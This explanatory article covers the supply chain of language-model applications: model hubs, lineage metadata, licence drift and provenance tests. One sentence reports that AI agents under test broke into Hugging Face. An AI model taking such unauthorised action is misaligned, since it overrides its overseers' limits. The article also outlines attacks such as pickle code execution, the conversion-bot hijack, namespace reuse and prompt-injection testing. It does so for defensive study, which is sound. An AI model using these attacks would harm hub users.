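# The supply chain of deployed language-model applications: model hubs, inference engines and agent libraries

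## What is a deployed language-model application made of?

A language-model application is a program that sends text to a large language model and acts on the reply, for instance by answering a customer or editing a file of code. Few organisations write the whole program themselves. Developers who want to run the model on their own machines usually download its *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, from a *model hub*, a website and programming interface for publishing and downloading models. They then install other people's free software to run the model, route requests to it and connect it to data. The application's supply chain consists of these parts, the people who make them and the channels that distribute them.

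Ordinary software also has a supply chain. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Supply Chain*, point out that the language-model chain in many ways contains the open-source one, because its tools are often open-source packages. The model at its centre is harder to inspect than a software library, whose source code a programmer can in principle read. Nobody can tell how a model will treat a given sentence by reading its eight billion numbers. Anyone who downloads a model therefore relies heavily on knowing who made it and from what.

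### One application, layer by layer

Suppose that an online shop uses existing software to run an assistant that answers customers' questions about their orders. Its developers chose an open model with 8 billion parameters, or weights. At the usual 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 16 gigabytes of memory, which is more than the shop wants to use. So they downloaded a *quantized* version, which stores each weight at lower precision. At 4 bits, the weights take up about 4 gigabytes, plus a little for scaling factors. Someone on the hub Hugging Face, whom the shop doesn't know, made this version from a model that another company had fine-tuned from the original. The original is called the *base model*, and the other two are called *derivatives*.

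Three pieces of software stand between those weights and the customer. vLLM is an *inference engine*, which loads the weights onto a graphics processor (GPU) and answers requests over the network. LiteLLM is a *gateway*, which routes requests from applications to model providers and holds the access keys. LangChain is an *orchestration library*, which the shop's own code uses to connect the model to prompts, memory and tools. The tools here are a search function for the help pages and a database of support tickets.

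A customer types that a parcel has not arrived. The LangChain code combines the message with the shop's instructions and a description of the two tools, and sends them to LiteLLM. LiteLLM checks the application's key, picks a model and forwards the request to vLLM. In vLLM, a *chat template*, a small program that ships with the model, turns the conversation into one long string, and a tokenizer cuts the string into numbered pieces. The model outputs a request to look up the order in the ticket database. LangChain runs the lookup, adds the result to the conversation and sends it through the same steps again. The model produces a reply for the customer only on this second pass.

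| Layer | What it supplies | What it relies on | Secrets within its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model repository | Weights, settings, tokenizer, chat template | The uploader, the safety of the uploader's account, the makers of every earlier model in the line | None while the files lie on disk; everything the engine can reach, if a file brings code that runs |
| vLLM | The model's answers, computed on the GPU | The repository's files, PyTorch and many other packages, fellow vLLM processes where several machines share one model | All prompts and answers in plain text; the hub access token, if the server has one |
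| LiteLLM | One address and one request format for all models; routing, budgets, logs | Its configuration, its packages, the replies of the engine and of outside providers | Keys for every outside provider, the keys it issues to applications, often the logged conversations |
| LangChain and the shop's code | Prompts, memory, the loop that runs tools | Model output that selects a tool and its arguments; text that the tools return; its packages | The gateway key, the search key, the database password |
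| Search tool and ticket database | Facts about products and orders | The arguments that arrive from the layer above; whatever customers and page authors wrote | Customers' names, addresses and complaints |

The last column depends on the fact that Python, the language of most of this software, does not isolate packages within a running program from one another. A minor package that LangChain pulls in can read the database password as easily as the shop's own code can. Such a package is a *transitive dependency*, present only because another package needs it, and the developers may never have heard of it. A gateway holds more keys than any other layer, which partly explains why attackers have compromised LiteLLM.

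The harm a bad component can do depends on permissions as well as on secrets. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, observe that the same string can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot but dangerous in an agent that is allowed to write to a database. If the shop's assistant can only read tickets, a manipulated answer may mislead a customer or leak a record. With write access, the assistant could also close or alter complaints.

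### What a model repository holds, and what loading it does

A repository on Hugging Face is a folder with a version history, which the hub manages with Git, the tool that programmers use for source code. For the shop's model it would typically hold:

- the weights, in one or more files, today mostly in *safetensors*, a format that holds only numbers and a description of their layout;
- `config.json`, which gives the architecture, the number of layers and their sizes;
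- the tokenizer's vocabulary and rules;
- the chat template, either in a file of its own or inside the tokenizer's settings;
- a model card, the page on which the uploader describes the model and, if so inclined, its licence and its base model;
- sometimes Python files, for an architecture that the standard libraries do not yet support.

*GGUF*, the format of the engines llama.cpp and Ollama, packs weights, settings and chat template into a single file.

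Most Python programs open such a repository with Transformers, a library that Hugging Face maintains, and its function `from_pretrained`. The programmer passes it a name made up of an account and a model. What follows looks like one step in the code and is in fact a series of decisions:

1. The library looks for a local folder with that name. If it finds none, it treats the name as an address on Hugging Face and, unless the caller asks for something else, takes the current state of the main branch.
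2. It downloads the configuration and reads the model type. The repository may instead hold an *adapter*, a small file of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour. In that case, if the companion library for adapters is present, the loader also fetches the base model that the adapter's settings name, possibly from a different account.
3. It chooses the program code for the model. For a known architecture it uses its own. For an unknown one the configuration can point to Python files supplied by the uploader, and the library runs them only if the caller has agreed, normally by setting the option `trust_remote_code`.
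4. It downloads the weights. It prefers safetensors, but it can fall back on older files in *pickle*, Python's built-in serialization format, which can run code as it loads.
5. It keeps the files in a local cache. On later calls it asks the hub whether the branch has moved, and downloads whatever is new.
6. It builds an empty model of the shape that the configuration describes, copies each block of numbers into the slot with the matching name, and hands the finished model to the program.

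A second call fetches the tokenizer and the chat template. vLLM works similarly. It uses Transformers to read the configuration and the tokenizer, but for common architectures it has its own model code and weight-loading routine.

None of the steps establishes who made the files or what they were made from. Step 5 also means that the shop can end up with a different model without changing its own code. If the uploader, or someone who has stolen the uploader's password, replaces the weights, the server may load the replacement the next time it restarts.

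The standard remedy is *pinning*, which means fixing a dependency to one exact version or content hash. A *content hash* is a short number computed from a file's bytes so that, in practice, any change to the file changes the number. A *revision* is one particular state of a repository, which a caller can select by branch, tag or commit identifier. A shop that pins its model to a commit gets the same files on every restart, even if the main branch changes.

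Pinning prevents unexpected changes but also leaves known flaws in place, so operators also have to follow vulnerability reports. A *CVE identifier* is the public catalogue number of a known vulnerability. A *CVSS severity score* rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10, based on factors such as whether an attacker can reach it over the network and whether the attack needs a password. *Remote code execution* means that an attacker can run code of their choice on a computer from another machine. On an inference server, that usually gives the attacker the access listed for vLLM in the table, including access to every prompt.

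### The same assistant with a rented model

The shop could instead send its requests to a model that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs on its own servers. The provider then maintains the repository, the tokenizer, the chat template, the inference engine and the GPU. The shop can neither inspect these components nor choose their versions, and it cannot compute a hash of the weights because it never receives them. It also has to protect an access key, which will cost it money if somebody steals it, and its customers' messages now leave its premises.

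In the upper half of the stack, LangChain, the search tool and the ticket database do the same work as before, with the same packages and passwords. Many companies also keep a gateway, since gateways are largely meant for switching between providers. A compromised release of LiteLLM or LangChain would therefore threaten both versions of the assistant, while a malicious weight file would threaten only the first.

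An application that calls a hosted model may also depend on a model hub. Search tools often rely on a small *embedding model*, which turns text into lists of numbers so that the program can find passages with similar meaning, and developers commonly download that model from a hub. A team may therefore run `from_pretrained` every time its search service starts, even if it believes that it only calls a hosted model.

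### Components and dependencies

Wang and colleagues give the chain a formal definition. They treat it as a network

$$S = (C, D),$$

where $C$ is the set of components and $D$ the set of dependencies between them. The components fall into five types: computational resources ($R$), tools ($T$), datasets (for which the paper reuses the letter $D$), models ($M$) and applications ($A$). A dependency $d_{ij}$ runs from type $i$ to type $j$ when trouble in the first can affect the second.

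For the shop, $R$ is the GPU server. $T$ includes vLLM, LiteLLM, LangChain, PyTorch and the quantization program. The datasets are the base model's training text and the examples that the fine-tuning company added. $M$ contains the base model, the fine-tuned model and the quantized model, and $A$ is the assistant. The fine-tuned model depends on the base model, and the quantized model depends on the fine-tuned model, both through $d_{MM}$. The assistant depends on the quantized model through $d_{MA}$ and on LangChain through $d_{TA}$. A faulty quantization program would damage the weights through $d_{TM}$.

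Five types allow 25 ordered pairs, and the paper lists nine. Some of the pairs it omits matter here. It lists no dependency from models to tools, although a weight file that runs code can attack the tool that opens it. The paper does name such deserialization attacks among its research topics. It also lists no dependency from datasets to applications, although the assistant reads tickets when it answers, long after training. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang cover this second gap by considering an attacker who controls content that the application may later retrieve, such as support tickets. The hub, which is also not one of the five types, is better understood as a channel that many of the $d_{MM}$ and $d_{MA}$ links share.

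In practice, the types matter less than the individual parts. The application can be drawn as a graph, with one point for each package, file and model, and an arrow from each part to whatever uses it. The parts that can harm the assistant are those with a chain of arrows leading to it, and a flaw in any part can affect everything downstream of it. Low risks for individual parts can add up to a substantial risk for the whole. For example, if 200 packages each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious compromise in a given year, and the events were independent, the chance of at least one would be $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or about 18 per cent. These inputs are made up, and real compromises are not independent, since one stolen password can give access to several packages at once.

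### Hugging Face and the cost of a single hub

Hugging Face started in New York in 2016 as the maker of a chatbot app for teenagers. Its French founders, Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf, released the model behind the chatbot as open source, and the company then became a platform for sharing machine-learning models. It had about 250 employees in 2025. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which is buying the company, gives the latest public figures in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026): more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 18 million users, along with 200,000 companies using the platform. These are the buyer's round numbers, and the number of uploads is a poor measure of how many distinct models there are.

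Press reports of an agreement for Nvidia to buy Hugging Face appeared in late August 2026. The companies signed on 2 September and announced the sale the next day, at a price of $12.93 billion. The sale has not closed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that, as of 4 December, the parties were still aiming for the first half of 2027, subject to clearance by regulators. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the US Department of Justice had been asking whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, and how Nvidia might use the platform against rivals. NDTV ran the story as *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such an inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing and may lead to no action.

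Huang promises that the hub will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will need Nvidia's chips to use it. Nvidia could keep that promise and still arrange for models on the hub to run fastest on its own hardware, a worry that The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) relays from commenters on social media. Lilly (2026), in *It's Official*, recalls that Delangue had earlier described concentration of power as the biggest risk in AI. Delangue had also turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia.

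For someone in the shop's position, who owns the hub probably matters less than how much passes through it. vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama can all fetch models from Hugging Face, and Transformers treats a bare model name as an address there. An outage can stop a new server from starting if it has no cached copy. A policy change, or a government restriction of the kind that Nvidia warns about in a filing, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*, could remove a model from thousands of deployments at their next download. Anyone who breaks into the hub, as AI agents under test at OpenAI did in July 2026, is in a position to affect nearly everyone who depends on it. Concentration also has a benefit, because one company can scan uploads for everybody and remove malicious files from the place where most people would have found them.

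Besides Hugging Face, Wang and colleagues name one other general hub, ModelScope, which Alibaba runs. Google's Kaggle distributes models alongside datasets, Ollama has its own library, and the large cloud providers offer their customers catalogues of models. Many of the models on these services are copies or conversions of those on Hugging Face, so switching hubs often leaves the shop dependent on the same model maker. The shop can also keep its own copy. Storing 4 gigabytes costs almost nothing, and a server that loads a pinned model from the shop's own disk can restart without a hub.

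## How do models on a hub descend from one another, and where is the record lost?

The parent of the shop's quantized model is another company's fine-tuned model, and its grandparent is the base model that company started from. The shop knows this only because the uploaders wrote it on their model pages. If researchers later find a *backdoor* in the base model (hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present), the shop needs this history to learn that its own copy may contain the backdoor too. On Hugging Face the history has many gaps, and the model files alone are often not enough to fill them.

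### Six ways to make one model from another

*Fine-tuning* continues an existing model's training on new examples. Each training step shifts the weights slightly, so after full fine-tuning nearly every weight differs a little from the parent's. The number of layers and their shapes usually stay the same.

An adapter leaves the parent's weights as they are and adds a correction. In the most common design, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the program replaces a matrix of weights $W$ with

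$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices whose product has the same shape as $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the two together hold about 131,000. The uploader publishes only these small matrices. A developer can instead add $BA$ to $W$ permanently and publish the sum, which then looks like any other fine-tuned model.

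Quantization rounds a model's weights. With a step of 0.05, weights of 0.23 and 0.26 both become 5 steps, which the engine reads back as 0.25, so nobody can recover the parent model's exact weights from the quantized file.

*Merging* combines two or more models of the same architecture by arithmetic. In the simplest version, the new weights are a weighted average,

$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_1 + (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_2,$$

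where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parents' weights and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Merging needs no training, so hobbyists can do it on an ordinary computer. With equal shares, a merged weight of 0.4 could have come from 0.3 and 0.5, or just as well from 0.1 and 0.7.

Format conversion usually copies a model's weights unchanged into a different file format, for instance from pickle to safetensors. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. The student may have a different architecture and need not contain any of the teacher's weights. It often starts from an existing base model, in which case its weights come from that model and much of its behaviour comes from the teacher.

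| Method | Weights in the new files | Label on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The parent's layout, with most numbers slightly changed | Fine-tune |
| Adapter | A small correction, useless without the parent | Adapter |
| Quantization | The parent's numbers, rounded | Quantize |
| Merging | A combination of several parents' numbers | Merge |
| Format conversion | Usually the same numbers in another container | None |
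| Distillation | Numbers trained on another model's answers | None |

All six produce files with new content hashes. Comparing hashes can establish that two files are identical, but not how similar they are, so it can't distinguish a faithful conversion of a model from an unrelated model.

### A field that the uploader fills in

Hugging Face records a model's parent in the `base_model` field at the top of the model card. The uploader fills in the field, and the hub turns it into a searchable tag. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) describes the tag for a fine-tuned model as `base_model:finetune:` followed by the parent's account and model name. The field names a repository but not a revision, so if the parent's owner has since replaced the weights, even a correct entry doesn't show which version the child came from.

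Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, checked how reliable the entries are. From the most-downloaded tenth of text-generation models, they drew a random sample of 378. Two experienced developers then traced each model's origin by hand, using makers' websites and code repositories, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 177 models that named a parent, 172 named it correctly. Of the 201 that named none, 79 did have one. This gives

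$$\text{precision} = \frac{172}{177} \approx 97.2\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{172}{172 + 79} \approx 68.5\%.$$

A declared parent is nearly always correct, but about four in ten of the models without one were also derivatives. The true recall may be even lower than measured, because the reviewers relied on public documentation and could easily have missed derivatives whose makers hid the parent everywhere.

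Some omissions look like oversights. For example, Google did not link its fine-tuned `gemma-2b-it` to the base model. Others result from the short list of labels. A conversion of Qwen3-0.6B for Apple's MLX software is labeled as a fine-tune, although its maker only changed the format.

Despite these gaps, the field is the main tool for tracing a bad model's descendants. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) followed the tags from 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe to 419 fine-tuned derivatives. If the tags had the same recall here as in the sample of 378, the true number would be about 610. Not every descendant inherits the danger. For example, one sentiment classifier was flagged for its pickle file, but only some of its 24 fine-tuned descendants kept the unsafe format.

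### Large families and long chains

Two teams have mapped the declared relations across the whole hub. Laufer and colleagues downloaded the metadata of 1.86 million models through the hub's API, then fetched the model cards one by one. Chen and colleagues used a snapshot of 1,817,398 models taken on 25 June 2025.

A medium-sized family in the first dataset descends from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and has 147 members. The base model has 18 direct children, five fine-tuned and the rest quantized. Only two of the children, both fine-tuned, have descendants, but one of these branches is large, and the family reaches five generations.

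Chen and colleagues found that 69 per cent of models on the hub had no declared parent or child. The remaining 31 per cent accounted for 88 per cent of downloads. Fine-tuning, including adapters, produced 79 per cent of the derived models, quantization about 19 per cent and merging 2 per cent. The paper gives 540,838 as both the number of derived models and the number of parent–child relations, but merged models have several parents, so there should be more relations than derived models.

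Four in five of the 25,184 families have at most five members, while the ten largest contain about 31 per cent of all models with a declared relation. The biggest family, descended from Alibaba's small model Qwen1.5-0.5B, has 32,554 members. A flaw in that model could in principle reach all of them, but many have hardly any users. Across all families, models in the first third of their line of descent averaged 469,382 downloads, compared with 1,029 for those in the last third.

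The study also counted about a million chains from a founding model to a final descendant, with an average length of six. One model can lie at the end of many chains. For example, ten generations of merging with two parents each time can give a single model $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ lines of descent. That probably explains why merging is the most common operation in nearly half of all chains, although few models are merges. The longest chain has 40 hops, all labelled as fine-tuning, from Cohere's Command R to a model called `command-r-1-layer`. The name suggests that somebody was removing layers, an operation for which the hub has no label.

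### What changes between parent and child

When a model's licence requires it, derivatives are supposed to keep that licence. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found different licences in 15 per cent of them. They could order the 20 most common licences so that 84 per cent of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one, compared with about half if the changes had been random. Commercial and otherwise restrictive licences tended to come early in the order. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the licence agreement, but when a child of a Gemma-licensed model had a different licence, it was most often Apache-2.0 or MIT. Both are *permissive* licences, which allow almost any reuse as long as the notices stay in place, and neither contains Gemma's restrictions on use.

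Licence terms also drift when programmers build a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched public code on GitHub for the names of popular models, then analysed the code to confirm that it loaded a model and did not just mention it in a comment. In 35.5 per cent of the links from a model to an application, permissive terms had replaced restrictive ones.

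*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, followed 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application to measure how often licence terms survive. In the chains where all three had a recognisable licence, permissive terms survived to the application 95 per cent of the time. No category of licence with stronger obligations survived in more than 7 per cent. StarCoder, a model for writing code, has a licence that forbids certain uses, but of the 321 applications that used it and declared a licence, 314 declared one of a different category.

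These studies count changes of licence label, which are not necessarily breaches of law. An application that downloads a model by name does not contain it, so lawyers could argue about whether the application's own licence has to repeat the model's terms. Courts are still working out which rights in training data extend to a model. It is easier to establish that a developer who reads only the last label will usually not learn of restrictions further up the supply chain.

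Even permissive licences normally require a copy of the licence text and the copyright notice. Jewitt (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that 95.8 per cent of the models audited lacked the required text. Only 5.75 per cent of applications preserved a compliant notice from the model they used.

Documentation also shrinks from parent to child. In the Laufer data, a parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and around 30 per cent of derivative models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A short card may be adequate if it points to a good one for the parent, but it then depends on the parent's page staying online.

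Safety tests of a parent are also a poor guide to its child's safety. Chen and colleagues tested popular parent-child pairs for vulnerability to *prompt injection*, in which text placed in the input tries to override the developer's instructions. In 19 pairs where the child was fully fine-tuned, the attacks' success rate rose by a median of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 16 pairs that used adapters or similar methods, the median change was zero. Most of the eight merged models resembled either their safest or their riskiest parent rather than the average. These samples are too small to predict the result for any particular model, but the findings are a good reason to test the deployed model itself.

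### Where the record breaks

Gaps in the record start with the training data. Only 7.1 per cent of models on Hugging Face name their training datasets in the metadata, according to Jewitt and colleagues, and a downloader has no routine way to check from the weights whether such a list is complete. Even a detailed list can leave licensing questions unanswered. The embedding model `all-MiniLM-L6-v2`, which 1,656 of the applications in the study use, is labelled Apache-2.0 and names 21 datasets. Nine of those datasets have no declared licence, and three require derivatives to keep their terms.

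When an uploader doesn't declare a model's parent, the model appears to have no ancestors. Statistical tests of descent can sometimes identify the parent, but somebody first has to suspect a relationship and find a candidate to compare. Declared parents can also be deleted. Over 17 weekly snapshots in 2025, uploaders deleted an average of 127 base models a week. By the study's count, each week's deletions left 528 descendants that nobody could trace. The deleted models' names remain in their children's metadata but no longer link to a model.

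When a third party converts a model file, the maker's published hash no longer matches the file that people use. Hugging Face offered a conversion service to help users move from pickle to safetensors, and the security company HiddenLayer (2024) showed in February that an attacker could take it over. Anyone could submit the name of a public repository. The service then loaded the old file, wrote a safetensors version, and proposed it to the repository's owner through an official bot account.

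The service was vulnerable because loading a pickle file can run code. According to HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, a malicious model could have stolen the bot's access key or altered every model that the service converted afterwards. Owners would have seen what looked like a security improvement from an official account. The converter compared the sizes of the old and new files, but altered weights can be the same size as the originals. HiddenLayer did not take the key, and it saw no sign of compromise in a popular Google model that had accepted one of the bot's files. By then the bot had made 42,657 contributions. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), a review of the safetensors library, had already reported code execution in the PyTorch conversion program.

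HiddenLayer warned Hugging Face before publishing. PyTorch, the library whose loading function the service used, has since changed that function's defaults to reject most embedded code. The spread of safetensors has also reduced the need for this conversion. But strangers still make many quantized and GGUF versions, and users face the same question of whether the new file is faithful to the original. If the conversion involved no rounding, a user can check this with a program that safely reads both files and compares them number by number.

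Merging increases the amount of information the record must contain. To repeat a merge, a user needs every parent, the exact revision of each, the merging method and all its settings. One model in Chen and colleagues' dataset lists 65 parents. If any one of them is missing, nobody can reproduce the merged model exactly.

Distillation can leave even less of a record. The teacher may be a hosted model, such as one of OpenAI's, whose weights are not public. A useful record would consist of the prompts, the teacher's answers and the teacher's version, but the hub has no relation label to connect these to the student. An uploader can describe the process on the model card, but a tool that follows only the `base_model` tags will miss the teacher unless someone has listed it in those tags under another label.

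The record also breaks when models are copied to other registries, as thousands of Hugging Face models have been to Kaggle. A team that installs a copy may never see the original page, the warnings later added to it or the owner's name. If the copy is exact and the original still exists, matching their hashes can link the two again.

### A name can change hands

Unless a user pins a version, a model's name points to whatever its owner last uploaded. Over those 17 weeks, 8 per cent of models received an update that changed more than the documentation. Only 0.1 per cent of repositories used the metadata field that points to a newer version.

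The owner of a model's name can also change. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that after an owner deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register its name. Programs that requested one of the old models would get an error until somebody recreated the account and uploaded a model under the old name. After that, the programs would load the replacement.

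A transfer of ownership can make it harder to notice that a model has been replaced. When an owner moves a model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address, so existing programs keep working. If the old account is later deleted and a stranger registers its name, a new model at the old address takes precedence over the redirect. Programs that still use the old address then load the stranger's model without interruption, under the name their users originally chose to trust.

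The researchers tested this on Google's Vertex AI, a service for running models in the cloud. They found that Vertex still offered models whose authors' Hugging Face accounts no longer existed. They registered one of those account names and uploaded a model that opened a connection to their own server. When Vertex deployed the model, the researchers gained access to the isolated environment where it ran. A similar test worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, and they found thousands of projects on GitHub that referred to reusable names. They later removed their test code.

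Saraf and Balassiano had reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google began daily scans that block models whose authors have disappeared. In September 2025, they still considered the general risk unresolved. Pinning a model to a specific commit protects well against this particular attack, because the download fails if the attacker's replacement repository does not contain that commit.

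Few applications seem to check a model's origin themselves. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files that used flagged models and found that none of the recurring code patterns included such a check. They looked for common patterns, so they could have missed an unusually careful project.

### The shop's model in four steps

The shop can check some of its model's history. Suppose a cloud provider has copied the quantized model into its catalogue, and the shop wants to install it from there.

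1. **An organisation trains the base model.** The shop can download the weights from the maker's official account and compare their hashes with the ones listed there. A valid signature would also connect the files to the holder of a signing key. For the training data, the shop has to rely on what the maker discloses.

2. **A company fine-tunes it.** The hash no longer matches the base model's. The shop can still compare the number and shapes of the layers, the tokenizer and the weights themselves, and close agreement would support the declared parentage. It cannot reconstruct the company's training examples or rule out that some of them taught the model unwanted behaviour.

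3. **A stranger quantizes the result to 4 bits.** If the stranger has named the program, its version and its settings, the shop can download the company's 16-bit model and repeat the process. Identical output would settle the matter. With simple rounding, the shop can also check that each weight lies within half a step of the original, for example within 0.025 if the step is 0.05. More elaborate methods adjust weights to compensate for earlier rounding errors, so this limit does not apply to them. Even a faithful quantization needs its own safety tests, because rounding can change behaviour. If the stranger left `base_model` blank, the shop may not know which model to compare.

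4. **The cloud provider copies the files.** The shop can compute the hash of every file, including the chat template, and compare it with the stranger's repository on Hugging Face. If all of them match, the copy is exact. If the stranger's account has disappeared, the shop needs an earlier download or a saved list of hashes for the comparison.

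## Can a model's origin be worked out after the fact?

A model's origin can often be worked out, at least when the model is a close relative of its ancestor and nobody has tried to disguise it. Even if the stranger who quantized the shop's model left `base_model` blank, the copy's weights and answers usually still resemble those of its ancestors. It is hard to decide how much resemblance is too much for coincidence, because unrelated models may have learned from many of the same web pages. A tester who has the weights can settle this much more firmly than one who can only send the model questions.

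### Comparing the weights

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, treat the question as a statistical test. Their *null hypothesis*, the assumption that the evidence has to overturn, is that the two models are independent:

$$H_0:\ \theta_1 \perp \theta_2,$$

where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the two sets of weights. Developers fill a new model with random numbers before training it. Two models count as independent here if they began from separate random numbers, even if they then learned from the same data.

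The test relies on being able to shuffle a neural network's *hidden units*, the thousands of small calculations in each layer whose results the layer adds up. The order of a sum doesn't matter, so the model gives the same answers after a shuffle, as long as each unit's weights move with it. The starting weights are random, and every order of the units is equally likely. Ordinary training adjusts each unit based on its weights, regardless of its position, so shuffling the units before training would have produced a shuffled version of the finished model. The same training was therefore as likely to produce any shuffled copy as the original model.

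If the other model is unrelated, it has no reason to resemble the actual order more than a shuffled one. A fine-tuned child, by contrast, inherits its parent's order, so unit 500 in the child still looks like unit 500 in the parent. The tester makes $T$ shuffled copies of the first model, measures how similar each is to the second, and counts how many do at least as well as the original:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{t : \phi(\pi_t(\theta_1), \theta_2) \ge \phi(\theta_1, \theta_2)\}}{T + 1}.$$

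Here $\phi$ is any measure of similarity and $\pi_t$ is the $t$-th shuffle. The paper breaks ties at random, while this simpler version counts every tie against a relationship. The result is a valid *p-value*, meaning that if the models are independent, it falls below 0.05 at most 5 per cent of the time. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/100.

Getting a much smaller p-value this way would take a huge number of shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also use a shortcut. For each layer, a program pairs every unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then checks whether the pairs follow the original order. With $h$ units, and with unit $i$ paired to unit $\pi(i)$, the rank correlation is

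$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h} (\pi(i) - i)^2}{h(h^2 - 1)}.$$

$r$ is 1 if every unit pairs with the unit of the same number in the other model, and close to 0 for unrelated models. A standard formula converts $r$ into a p-value, and another combines the p-values of all the layers.

The researchers tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama architecture. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values below about $10^{-308}$, the limit of the computer's usual number format. One of the related models was Llemma, whose makers had trained it on 750 billion further tokens (pieces of text), more than a third of what Meta had used for Llama 2. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2.

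The test's guarantee against false alarms requires assumptions about only one of the models, the one whose units the tester shuffles. A developer can therefore test someone else's model without knowing how it was trained. However, someone who copies a model can hide the relationship from this test by reordering the copy's units, which doesn't change its outputs.

Zhu and colleagues designed another test for that case. In Llama-style models, each hidden unit multiplies two numbers that come from separate weight matrices, so reordering the units leaves the model's answers unchanged only if both matrices are reordered in the same way. The test pairs up the units of two models twice, once using each matrix, and checks whether the two pairings agree. It still recognised a Llama 2 derivative after the researchers replaced any one of its 32 blocks of hidden units with a newly trained one. It also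 works between models of different sizes. For example, it showed which layers Meta had probably kept from Llama 3.1-8B when it cut that model down to make Llama 3.2-3B.

This more robust test has no mathematical guarantee, although its results on 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much like true p-values. The researchers also trained two models on identical data from separate random starts and compared them at four stages, getting 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03. With the usual cutoff of 0.05, a tester would have wrongly called the last pair related. Models that really are related score so close to zero that a far stricter cutoff would miss few of them.

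### Rebuilding a family tree

A tiny p-value doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. To place the shop's model in a family, a tester needs some evidence of which model was derived from which.

Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, take it from upload dates. In more than 400,000 documented relationships on Hugging Face, the parent had the earlier date 99.73 per cent of the time. Their program first measures the distance between each pair of models,

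$$D_{ij} = \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2,$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between their weights. A sample of 100 neurons per model is usually enough. The program groups nearby models into families, then goes through each family in order of upload and looks for a parent among the closest earlier models.

The model with the closest weights may be a sibling rather than the parent. This can happen when somebody fine-tunes one parent ten times with slightly different settings. But when somebody saves ten successive versions during a single training run, each version descends from the one before. The program distinguishes these cases by checking whether models with similar weights are also close in time. It also assumes that quantized models have no children, which was true of 99.41 per cent of them.

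The method found the correct parent for 79 per cent of models in a Qwen family, 80 per cent in a Llama family and 85 per cent in a family of Stable Diffusion image models. Dropping the rule about quantized models cut the Llama figure to 37 per cent. An earlier method, from *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), had rebuilt a well-documented group of five Stable Diffusion models with only one wrong link. On these three larger families, it found the correct parent for 33 per cent of the Qwen models, 19 per cent of the Llama models and 51 per cent of the Stable Diffusion models.

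Even the newer figures may overstate how well the program works on models like the shop's. The researchers could score it only on documented relationships, and models from careless uploaders may be related in messier ways. For merged models, the program largely relies on the parents listed in the model card. Dates can also mislead, since a leaked derivative may reach the hub before its parent.

### Comparing the answers

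Often the tester has no weights, for instance when a company offers a model only through an online service. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same $T$ prompts to the suspected parent $f$ and the suspected child $g$ and compare only the first token of each reply. The prompts are short random sequences without an obvious continuation. The agreement rate is

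$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_j) = g(x_j)\},$$

the share of prompts $x_j$ on which both models choose the same token.

Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so no fixed rate of agreement proves descent. The researchers therefore measure how often the child agrees with *control models*, which do similar work but are not its ancestors. The suspected parent must agree with the child more often than every control does, by more than chance would explain.

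Suppose the shop tests its model against a suspected parent and three controls, using 1,000 prompts. All the counts here are invented.

| Model compared with the shop's | Same first token | $z$ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected parent | 420 | | |
| Control A | 310 | 5.1 | about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Control B | 290 | 6.1 | below $10^{-9}$ |
| Control C | 250 | 8.1 | below $10^{-15}$ |

For each control, $z$ is the parent's lead divided by the typical size of a chance difference:

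$$z = \frac{\mu - \mu_i}{\sqrt{2\bar\mu(1 - \bar\mu)/T}},$$

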